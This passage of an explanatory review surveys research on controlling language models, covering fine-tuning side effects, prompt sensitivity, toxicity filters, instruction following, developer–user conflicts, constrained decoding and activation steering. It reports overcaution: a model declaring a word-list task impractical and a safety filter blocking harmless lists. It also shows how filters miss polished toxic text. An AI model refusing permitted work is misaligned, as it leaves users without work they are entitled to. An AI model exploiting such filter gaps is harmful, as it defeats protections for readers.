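| Heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |

The copies performed almost identically on ordinary photographs but differed noticeably on distorted ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the distorted ones. It was somewhat better at predicting accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, where the correlation for BiT was 0.47.

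The team found the same pattern in text. They pretrained BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models correlated closely with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. However, the models differed in how strongly they linked professions with gender. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

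Differences between copies are the evidence for underspecification, because a flaw in the data would affect every copy in a similar way. As an example of such a flaw, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles. Those marks predict cancer in the training pictures, so every well-trained copy should learn to use them. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure.

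The table also shows that underspecification cannot account for most of the loss on distorted photographs. ResNet-50 lost 56 points on pixelated pictures, and the typical difference between copies was about 2 points, so choosing the best seed would recover little. D'Amour and colleagues could reply that changing the seed explores only some of the models that fit the data, and they describe their method as conservative. The experiments are also old. Changing the pretraining seed of a leading 2026 model would require another full pretraining run for each version, though changing only the fine-tuning seed would take much less compute.

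D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing each behaviour that matters separately, for example by comparing subgroups or by changing one detail of an input and checking whether the output changes. This advice applies whatever the size of the effect. A hospital that fine-tunes a model twice on the same letters should therefore test both versions in ophthalmology, even if their scores in cardiology are identical.

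### How fine-tuning can damage what pretraining learned

Fine-tuning can also systematically worsen performance outside the new data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting a pretrained model. Both add a new final layer, the head, which turns the model's internal features into an answer. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, while linear probing trains only the head and leaves the features unchanged.

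Their theory uses a model with two linear layers, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B turns the input x into features and v is the head. If the model's error on training example i is rᵢ = vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ, the gradient of the total squared error with respect to B is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i r_i\, v\, x_i^{\top}$$

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, so that xᵢᵀu = 0 for all i, the gradient has no effect on Bu, the features in that direction. Training does change the features in the directions that the training data cover, and it fits the head to those changed features.

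As a numerical example of the damage, let x₁ be the severity of a patient's heart findings, x₂ the severity of the eye findings, and y = 2(x₁ + x₂) the true risk. The model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has produced ideal features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the new head starts at v = 0. The hospital trains the model only on cardiology patients, for whom x₂ = 0.

Linear probing raises v to 2, so the prediction becomes 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is also correct for eye patients. Full fine-tuning raises both v and b₁ until their product is 2, but b₂ stays at 1 because no training patient has any eye findings. If the training steps are very small, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, which gives b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. The prediction becomes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. The model's predictions are now correct in cardiology, but they underestimate the risk from every eye finding by more than a third.

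Kumar and colleagues proved a general version, in which fine-tuning from a random or zero head has some error outside the training data at every point in training, so stopping early does not avoid it. The result assumes that the pretrained features are good and that the training data leave some directions uncovered. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on the training distribution because it can adjust them.

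The remedy is to train the head alone first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, v has already reached 2 when full fine-tuning begins, so the training error is zero and the parameters don't change. Kumar and colleagues proved that this works when the features are perfect, but not when they have errors.

They then tested all three methods on image classifiers, using ten pairs of training data and shifted test data:

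| Method | Accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, closely resemble the original data, as the theory would predict. With a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning did better on shifted data as well (71% against 66% in one test), which is also consistent with the theory.

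One dataset raises the average gap between the two methods on shifted data from about 5 points to 7. In that dataset, the model learned from sketches and then had to recognise photographs, paintings and clip art. Full fine-tuning scored 55.5% on these and linear probing scored 79.7%. Full fine-tuning was also worse on new sketches, so it did not gain accuracy on familiar data in exchange for its lower accuracy on shifted data.

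Direct measurements of the features only partly support the mechanism. In the linear model, fine-tuning does not move features outside the training directions. In a real network trained to recognise animals, however, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images by 0.0167 on average, nearly as far as those of ordinary images (0.0188). Training the head first reduced both movements to about 0.001.

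How much of this applies to chat assistants is uncertain. In the theory, the damage comes largely from a new output layer that starts far from the right values, but a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its letters normally keeps the existing output layer. The argument still seems likely to apply in part, because training on cardiology letters does not penalize the model for losing accuracy on questions about eyes.

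### A Taylor expansion of the response to rewording

Rewording a request can change the answer even without a distribution shift. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for an explanation inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers called hidden states, and the later layers use these to compute the probability of the next token. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, let Δh = h₁ − h₀, and let π(y | h) be the probability of a token y. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with its tangent, gives

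$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\;\approx\;\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}\,\Delta h$$

The gradient on the right shows how strongly the log probability responds to each number in the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side cannot be larger in size than

$$\lVert\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\rVert\cdot\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

Rewording would therefore have little effect if the two prompts produced nearly the same hidden state, or if the probability hardly changed with the difference between the states. The formula applies only when the hidden states are close enough for the tangent to be accurate, and it covers only one token of the answer.

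Liu and Chu tested the idea on 11 open-weight models with at most 4 billion parameters. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets, most of them multiple-choice. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the distance and the gradient still rose. An image classifier, by contrast, brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning instead of clustering them.

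That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because part of the apparent dispersal may be a change of scale. For the image classifier, they rescaled every vector to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows that they did not do the same for the language model, and hidden states often become longer in later layers. Such a large distance also makes it doubtful that the tangent is still accurate.

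A high upper limit on the change in log probability does not guarantee a large change. With a gradient of length 0.05, a Δh of length 70 allows the log probability to change by up to 3.5, which is a 33-fold change in probability. But if Δh is at right angles to the gradient, the first-order change is zero. The limit did rise with a standard measure of prompt sensitivity within each model family, but each family had only two or three models.

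In the most direct test, Liu and Chu replaced the hidden state from one prompt with that from an equivalent prompt partway through the computation. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement, 1.66 with it a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. The same ordering appeared in all 11 models. This confirms that the difference in hidden states produces the difference in output, but under almost any theory, copying part of one computation into another would make the results more alike.

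The analysis also ranks kinds of rewording by how far they move the hidden state. Typing errors usually moved it furthest, then changes in spacing and punctuation, then synonyms. The main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether replacing words moves it further than rearranging them. Experiments that measure the model's answers are a better guide to which changes matter.

### Filters and the text that each prompt produces

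Developers often control output by adding a filter, a separate classifier that blocks unwanted text. The limits on what training can achieve that Wolf and colleagues proved do not cover such a filter, so it might seem to offer a way around them. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, point out that a filter has a distribution problem of its own. If x is a text and y records whether it is toxic, the filter's training data and the text that the model writes after prompt h follow

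$$p_D(x,y)=p_D(x)\,p^*(y\mid x),\qquad p_h(x,y)=p_h(x)\,p^*(y\mid x)$$

The rule p* that determines whether a text is toxic is the same in both, but the texts differ. Each prompt produces its own distribution p_h and so can cause a new covariate shift.

Suppose 10% of the model's replies to some prompt are toxic, and the filter blocks 90% of toxic replies and 5% of harmless ones. About 1.2% of the replies that get through are toxic. Suppose 10% of the replies to another prompt are also toxic, but these are in polished prose and the filter blocks only 30% of them. The toxic share of the replies that get through rises to about 7.6%, although neither the filter nor the language model has changed.

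A toxicity filter could realistically fail on polished prose. Toxic comments on an internet forum may contain more grammatical mistakes than civil ones, so a filter can learn to look for mistakes. Zheng and colleagues created an extreme version of this case. They used GPT-3 to add mistakes to the toxic comments in the training data and to the harmless comments in the test data, and they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training examples to strengthen the false clue. The resulting filter classified 6% of the test comments correctly, far worse than guessing.

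In a more natural test, they trained filters on comments from a news platform and applied them to text from GPT-3. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of toxic texts that a filter flags with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. The standard filter scored 0.54 on continuations of sentences from the web and 0.16 on replies to prompts about a "heated conversation". F1 also depends on how common toxic text is, so the shift may not explain all of the difference. Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier, also agreed less with human judges on the replies than on the continuations.

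Zheng and colleagues tried to fix the problem with invariant learning, which divides the training data into groups and penalises a filter for relying on clues that hold in only some of them. In the grammar experiment, this raised accuracy from 6% to 16% at best. On the GPT-3 text, no invariant learning method was significantly better than ordinary training unless the researchers used labelled examples from the new distribution to choose the settings. With such examples, one method reduced the filter's average loss on the "heated conversation" prompts from 1.02 to 0.69, but the filter's F1 score was still only 0.18.

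Ben-David's bound suits filters unusually well because they give a yes-or-no answer, the developer has their training data, and the language model can generate as much target text as needed. But the developer must calculate a separate divergence for each prompt, and can do so only for prompts that somebody has thought of in advance.

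## Experiments on control by instructions

Most people control a language model by telling it what they want. For example, a doctor might ask it to make a technical discharge letter easier to read. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely such rewrites follow the request and how much else they change.

### Rewriting as movement

Chang and colleagues score each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas compute all four scores, so no language model has to judge the result. Reading difficulty, for example, is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which rises with the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. The researchers rescale each score so that 0 and 1 lie near the extremes of a large collection of news articles, stories and social media posts. Each text is then a point in a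 four-dimensional space, and rewriting the text moves the point.

Let z₀ be the original text, z* the goal and ẑ the model's output. The miss, z* − ẑ, has a part of size p along the line from z₀ to z* and a part of size q at right angles to it. The three measures are

$$\text{steering error}=\lVert z^*-\hat z\rVert,\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac{p}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert},\qquad \text{side effect}=\frac{q}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

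In an example with only two dimensions, reading difficulty and formality, a text starts at (0.5, 0.5). The user wants it harder to read but equally formal, so the goal is (0.8, 0.5). The model's output is at (0.7, 0.3). It misses the goal by (0.1, 0.2), so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22. The text fell 0.1 short of the requested 0.3 increase in reading difficulty, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33. It also lost 0.2 in formality, out of a total movement of √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28, so the side effect is 0.2/0.28 ≈ 0.71.

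The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the requested movement and the actual one, so a score of 0.71 corresponds to 45 degrees. It measures unrequested change relative to the total change, so even a tiny unrequested change scores 1 if nothing else changed. A model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects but a miscalibration of 1.

### How far the rewrites went off course

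The main test paired each of 64 texts with 32 goals, making 2,048 requests. Every request named three of the four properties, as in "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal", with "slightly" or "much" to mark small and large changes. Chang and colleagues spread the goals evenly, so a rare request such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one. They tested OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and several open-weight families, none newer than spring 2025.

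The median steering error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.770 for random output. Larger models were better at judging the size of a change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved with size. Llama 3.3 70B had the best median, 0.718, which means that half of its rewrites deviated by at least 46 degrees from the requested direction.

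That number overstates how much the models changed the text in ways nobody requested. Suppose a user wants a text 0.3 more formal and 0.3 longer, and the model makes it 0.3 longer but no more formal. The change is 45 degrees off the requested direction, which gives a side effect of 0.71, although the model changed nothing the user wanted to keep. In a test with three requested properties, some of the "side effect" is a failure to change one of them enough.

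Chang and colleagues tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. More detailed prompts, with concrete suggestions such as combining short sentences, lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444 but left side effects high. An explicit instruction to change nothing else did not solve the problem of side effects either. Best-of-N sampling worked better. With four attempts per request and the best one chosen by the formulas, the small model reached a steering error of 0.404, lower than that of GPT-4.1 with a single attempt. But each doubling of the attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031.

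The third remedy was reinforcement learning with steering error as the penalty. This experiment used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one and kept the other, so any sideways movement was a genuine side effect. The averages were:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
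| Before, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training greatly improved calibration. The paper's text also reports that side effects fell to 0.121, but in its table that figure is for the best of 128 attempts, and side effects rose slightly after training. This comparison favors the untrained model, which avoided side effects on 13% of requests by returning the text unchanged. The trained model never did this. When the researchers rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, these fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.463, which is worse than leaving every text unchanged.

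Some side effects may come from the formulas used to score the text. When asked to make one text less formal, the trained model added slang such as "totally getting roasted" and a lot of filler. The average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, and the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, though few readers would find the slangy version almost three school years harder. When Chang and colleagues asked a language model which of two versions was harder to read or more formal, its answers matched the formulas about 73% of the time.

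### Many instructions at once

A hospital's letter template may contain dozens of rules. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested how performance falls as such rules accumulate. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that contains between 10 and 500 given words, and a program checks for each word. They ran 20 models five times at each list length. The table gives the percentage of required words that appeared in the report for five of them:

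| Model | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

The decline differed between models. The best reasoning models stayed near 100% up to 150 words or more and then dropped, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily, and the weakest models dropped sharply early on and levelled off between 7% and 15%. Around 150 to 200 words, most models were more likely to miss a word late in the list than an early one, but at 500 words this difference was much smaller.

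If misses were independent, even a model that includes 98.4% of 100 words would include all of them in only about one report in five. But not every miss means that the model lost track of the list. Given 500 words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list to include them all.

Newer models show much less of this failure. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI applications, reran IFScale in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Three of the original models scored close to their old results, but the new ones included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000, where GPT-5.5 still included 99%.

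The new models also failed in new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its whole output allowance on internal reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and said the task was impractical. Claude's safety filter blocked some requests because the list happened to combine words like "anthrax" and "cyanide". The rerun was informal and small, with 56 calls to DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92 to GPT-5.5 in total, but the improvement from 69% to 100% at 500 words is too large for that to explain.

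Arize takes the result as evidence, though not proof, that long lists of instructions of any kind are now practical. The inference is doubtful because including a word is one of the easiest instructions to follow. According to *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o followed a single instruction to include given keywords 98% of the time, but wrote a required number of sentences only 73% of the time and a required number of characters 62%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) treats the decline in compliance as instructions are added as a well-replicated finding. Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, likens it to a phase transition, an abrupt change of behaviour past some threshold.

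### Conflicts between developer and user

Instructions can also contradict each other. The developer of a product built on a language model usually writes a system message, which the software places before the user's messages. Under OpenAI's published rules of 2024, the model should follow the developer's instruction if it conflicts with the user's. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this in *Control Illusion*.

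They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as at least 300 words against fewer than 50, or all capitals against all lower case. Each requirement took a turn in the system message while its rival went into the user's message, which gave 1,200 cases. The table shows how often six models followed a single requirement, how often they obeyed the developer in a conflict, and how often they obeyed the requirement with priority after the researchers labelled both and added a sentence on which should win (all in per cent):

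| Model | Single requirement | Conflict | Conflict with stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 75.1 |

The models could meet the requirements but did not reliably give the system message priority. They also seldom mentioned the contradiction. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20% of cases. The content of a requirement often mattered more than its source. All six models tended to write in lower case rather than capitals, and to write ten or more sentences rather than fewer than five, whichever the developer had chosen.

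Whether a model is wrong to obey the user depends on which rule the user is overriding. If a hospital sets a default letter length of 300 words and a doctor asks for 50, the hospital may be happy with the shorter letter, but it would object if the doctor overrode a rule that protects patient data. Geng and colleagues tested only instructions about format and wording, which a program can check, so their results do not show how often users can override a safety rule.

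Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of conflict gave inconsistent gains on the other two. The OpenAI models did best, perhaps because OpenAI had trained them to rank instructions by source. Comparable figures for the leading models of 2026 apparently do not exist, so it is unclear whether those models do better. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still uses the test, which suggests that researchers do not consider the problem solved.

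### Requests spread over several turns

People often start with a vague request and add details later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared this with giving the full request at once. They split 600 test questions into pieces. For example, the first message of a word problem about making snowballs asked how long until Jay is ready, and later messages gave his speed, his target and the rate of melting. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The tested model could make several attempts, because the conversation ended only when it answered correctly or the pieces ran out.

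The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, solutions to arithmetic problems, captions for tables and summaries of about twenty documents. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored 39% lower on average when the request was split across several messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.4 to 68.1 on Python and from 97.8 to 36.3 on software commands. Rewording does not explain the loss, because the models kept about 95% of their original score when all the pieces were listed in a single message.

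Laban and Hayashi ran each case ten times to separate ability from consistency. They call the 90th-percentile score aptitude and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles unreliability. Splitting the request lowered aptitude by 16% but more than doubled unreliability, to about 50 points. A model could often still solve a problem on one run but fail badly on another. Turning off random sampling helped little, leaving a gap of about 30 points. Scores for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 still fell by 36% and 39%, despite their extra reasoning.

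The conversations suggest that the problem arose because models tended to give a full answer before they had the necessary facts, filled the gaps with guesses, and then built on that answer when they received the facts. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two turns were enough to cause the problem.

Newer models show this failure only slightly less than the best models of 2025 did. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had tested newer models and found losses of up to 33%. In the original experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost no more than 36%. Some of the newer models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. The retest did not include models released later in 2026.

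### Inability, ambiguity and tied properties

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it lacks the ability, because the instruction is ambiguous, or because the requested property usually appears together with another one in the training text. The experiments partly separate these causes.

When a model fails at a single clear request, as GPT-4o did with character counts, the most likely cause is inability. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) asked models for text with a score between 70 and 80 on a standard scale of reading ease. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 54% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60%, although both avoided forbidden keywords more than 99% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was much worse at avoiding keywords but hit the target reading range 81% of the time. Its ordinary style may already fall in that range, in which case its high success rate reflects luck more than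 control.

However, failing on one attempt does not prove that a model cannot do a task. When four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B include a much better rewrite, the model can produce that rewrite but does not do so reliably. The low aptitude loss in split conversations also suggests unreliability rather than inability.

Ambiguity explains much of the conflict result. A single sentence about priority raised Llama 3.1 70B from 14% to at most 37%, but labeling the two requirements raised it to 80%, so the model could apply a priority once the prompt made clear which requirement it referred to. Ambiguity also affects the rewriting test, because "slightly" more formal has no exact meaning. Chang and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting goals and outputs into the same broad bands. In split conversations, the opening message is ambiguous by design. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn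 Conversation* (2026) attributes the resulting loss to mismatched intent, while Laban and Hayashi attribute most of it to unreliability.

Models follow a request less accurately when it combines properties that don't usually occur together. Plain prose tends to be short and informal, while difficult prose tends to be formal. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when the request moved reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. The largest models from the other families showed the same pattern. The formulas for the two properties allow them to move in opposite directions, because a writer can combine formal vocabulary with short sentences.

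It is less certain that the correlations between properties come from the training text. In a preliminary analysis, Chang and colleagues compared the correlations in the original texts with those in the rewrites after accounting for the request. Several changed sign, so the models were not simply copying a pattern from the texts they were rewriting. The patterns in the pretraining data remain unknown because nobody measured them.

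Reinforcement learning appears to make side effects depend less on whether the requested changes go in the same direction or in opposite directions. The gap in side effects between the two kinds of request fell from 0.114 to 0.005, mainly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for changes in the same direction. For changes in opposite directions, which are more difficult, side effects barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

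### Artificial tests and correctable drafts

Some of these tests are artificial. Nobody needs a report containing 500 prescribed words, as IFScale requests, and researchers choose such requirements because a program can check them. *LiveBench* (2024), a general test of language models, kept only 16 of IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction because the others did not reflect real use. This criticism applies less to the rewriting study, since people do ask chat assistants for simpler, longer or more formal text. Still, Chang and colleagues gave rare requests as much weight as common ones, so their averages do not show how often an ordinary user would be disappointed.

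Models also fail to follow instructions when people grade the answers instead of automatic checks. In Deccan AI's *IF Benchmark*, a company study, experts wrote 278 prompts and three people graded each answer. GPT-5.2 broke format requirements in 16.6% of cases and Gemini 3.0 Pro in 7.7%. For tables, the figures were 42.6% and 10.6%. Yet GPT-5.2 scored about 11 points higher overall, so a model that follows instructions better overall can still be worse at following a particular kind.

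The sceptic can also point out that users do not have to accept the first draft. A doctor who receives a letter of 240 words can ask for a correction in one more message. Laban and Hayashi measured what happens when a model must revise its earlier work. They ended each split conversation with a message that repeated every piece of the request. This raised GPT-4o's average over four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when the same list arrived in a new conversation. Because the list was the same, the remaining gap of 14 points comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong drafts. Repeating all earlier pieces at every turn is more practical, because no one has to know which turn is the last, but it raised the score only to 65.3.

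The simulated user supplied missing facts but never told the model which part of a draft was wrong. A real user might get better results by pointing out the error, as in "you forgot the blood thinner". However, explicit correction does not always work, as the overshooting in the formality experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows. Laban and Hayashi think that real conversations go worse than their simulations, because real users may never supply all the facts. But the drop in performance may also be smaller with real users, since few of them reveal a request one fact at a time.

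When a conversation has gone wrong, the user's best option is probably to start again with the whole request in one message. That works only if the user notices the mistake. A doctor can see at a glance that a letter is too long, but has to check the patient's notes to find out that it leaves out a drug.

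## Experiments on control by decoding rules, activations and fine-tuning

A model can fail to follow an instruction, so developers also use methods that do not depend on the wording of a request. They can restrict which tokens the decoding software may pick, alter the model's hidden states while it runs, or fine-tune its parameters.

### Removing tokens that break a format

Software that reads a model's output usually needs a fixed format such as JSON, which stores data in labelled fields. Constrained decoding enforces the format with a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid. Before each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

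$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})=\frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t\in V_C]}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{s\in V_C}P(s \mid x, s_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, s_{<t} is the text so far, V_C is the set of allowed tokens, and Z_t is their total probability before rescaling.

Suppose the hospital's system wants a patient's platelet count, which is 89,000, as the only field of a JSON record. The model has just written "89". A JSON number cannot contain a comma or a word, so the software removes two of the five likeliest continuations (the probabilities are invented):

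| Next token | Probability before | Probability after | Value in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| , | 70% | 0% | none |
| 000 | 20% | 71.4% | 89000 |
| 0000 | 6% | 21.4% | 890000 |
| thousand | 2% | 0% | none |
| closing bracket | 2% | 7.1% | 89 |

Every record is now valid JSON, but more than a quarter contain the wrong count. The grammar specifies how a number is written but contains no information about the patient. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a test of software for structured output, gives a similar example in which blocking a comma may lead a model to write 890000.

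The same table helps to explain why researchers disagree about whether constraints do harm. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a constraint cannot lower the chance of a correct final answer if the prompt, the required format and the preceding reasoning stay the same. As long as the grammar allows every token of the correct answer Y*, its probability becomes

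$$P_C(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}\;\ge\;P(Y^*)$$

because no Z_t can exceed 1. In the example, the probability of "89000" rises from 20% to 71%. But the proof counts "89,000" as wrong, since it is not in the required format. A doctor would accept it, along with "89 thousand". If the comma always leads to the right number, the unconstrained model is correct 92% of the time by the doctor's standard, and the constraint lowers that to 71%.

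The proof also assumes that the constraint does not affect the model's reasoning. When a model has to reason inside a JSON field, the constraint can change that reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that accuracy could then rise or fall.

### The dispute over reasoning in JSON

A developer who wants JSON normally asks for it in the prompt as well as enforcing it, and either step could reduce accuracy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured them separately on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They used JSON and three other formats. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a free answer:

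| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |

For the six open-weight models (the first six rows), most of the loss comes from asking for a format in the prompt. Lee and colleagues report average losses of 3.9 points from the request and 1.6 from enforcement. The three commercial models lose nothing from the request alone, so the problem does not seem inherent in structured output. Some individual effects are much larger than the averages. On mathematics in JSON, Qwen3 8B lost 9.1 points from the request and 15.6 with enforcement. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics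 when the software enforced XML but gained about 2 when it enforced JSON.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that requesting JSON barely affects performance and enforcing it causes the loss. On school-level mathematics problems, enforcement lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 8B is the only model in both experiments, and enforcement lowered its score by similar amounts (2.1 points on average in the first, 1.2 in the second), but the results differ on the effect of the request. The second experiment's easier problems may explain the difference, since a model that hardly needs to reason is harmed less by reasoning in JSON.

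Model size is a poor predictor of which models lose accuracy when an output format is enforced during decoding. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested how accurately models write data records. Enforcement raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 75%, but lowered that of Hermes 4, which has 405 billion parameters, from 92.5% to 35.0%. Developers therefore have to test the combination of model, format and decoding software they plan to use.

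In their own experiments on open-weight models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constraints matched or improved accuracy when everything else was equal. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from ruling out answers that could not be right. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the constraint allowed only four-letter answers. Constraining the reasoning gave mixed results. Forcing every answer to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on mathematics, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on a 2026 competition by 6.6%.

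Despite disagreement about causes, most of this work is compatible with letting the model think in ordinary prose and enforcing the format only at the end. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B's writing quality fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, a typesetting format, but by 0.5 points when it wrote plain text first and converted it in a second step. Adding a second step nearly doubled the number of tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, while switching from free to constrained text within a single answer added fewer than 15 tokens.

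Constrained decoding can also enforce a maximum length. For example, it can stop a discharge letter at 150 words, but it cannot make the model mention the drug doses before then.

### Adding a direction to the hidden state

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's hidden states. To build one for formality, a researcher collects pairs of answers to the same question, one formal and one informal, and records the hidden state for each. Call these hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻. The aim is to find a single vector w that, when added to the informal states, brings them as close as possible to their formal partners:

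$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i^{+}-(h_i^{-}+w)\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{+}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{-}$$

which is the difference between the two means. This method is called DiffMean. When the model later writes a new text, the software scales w to length 1 and adds it to the hidden state with a strength α:

$$h' = h+\alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

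The right α varies from concept to concept. To choose it, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) first measured how strongly each concept registers along w in sample texts. It then multiplied the highest reading by each of 14 factors and kept the factor that produced the best text.

The derivation also shows how side effects can arise. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first for formality and the second for length, and the formal answers averaged (4, 3) and the informal ones (1, 2). Then the difference between the averages is w = (3, 1). Adding w makes a text longer as well as more formal, only because the formal examples happened to be longer. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers without such clear meanings, so an accidental difference between the two sets of examples is hard to spot.

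### Broad traits and exact words

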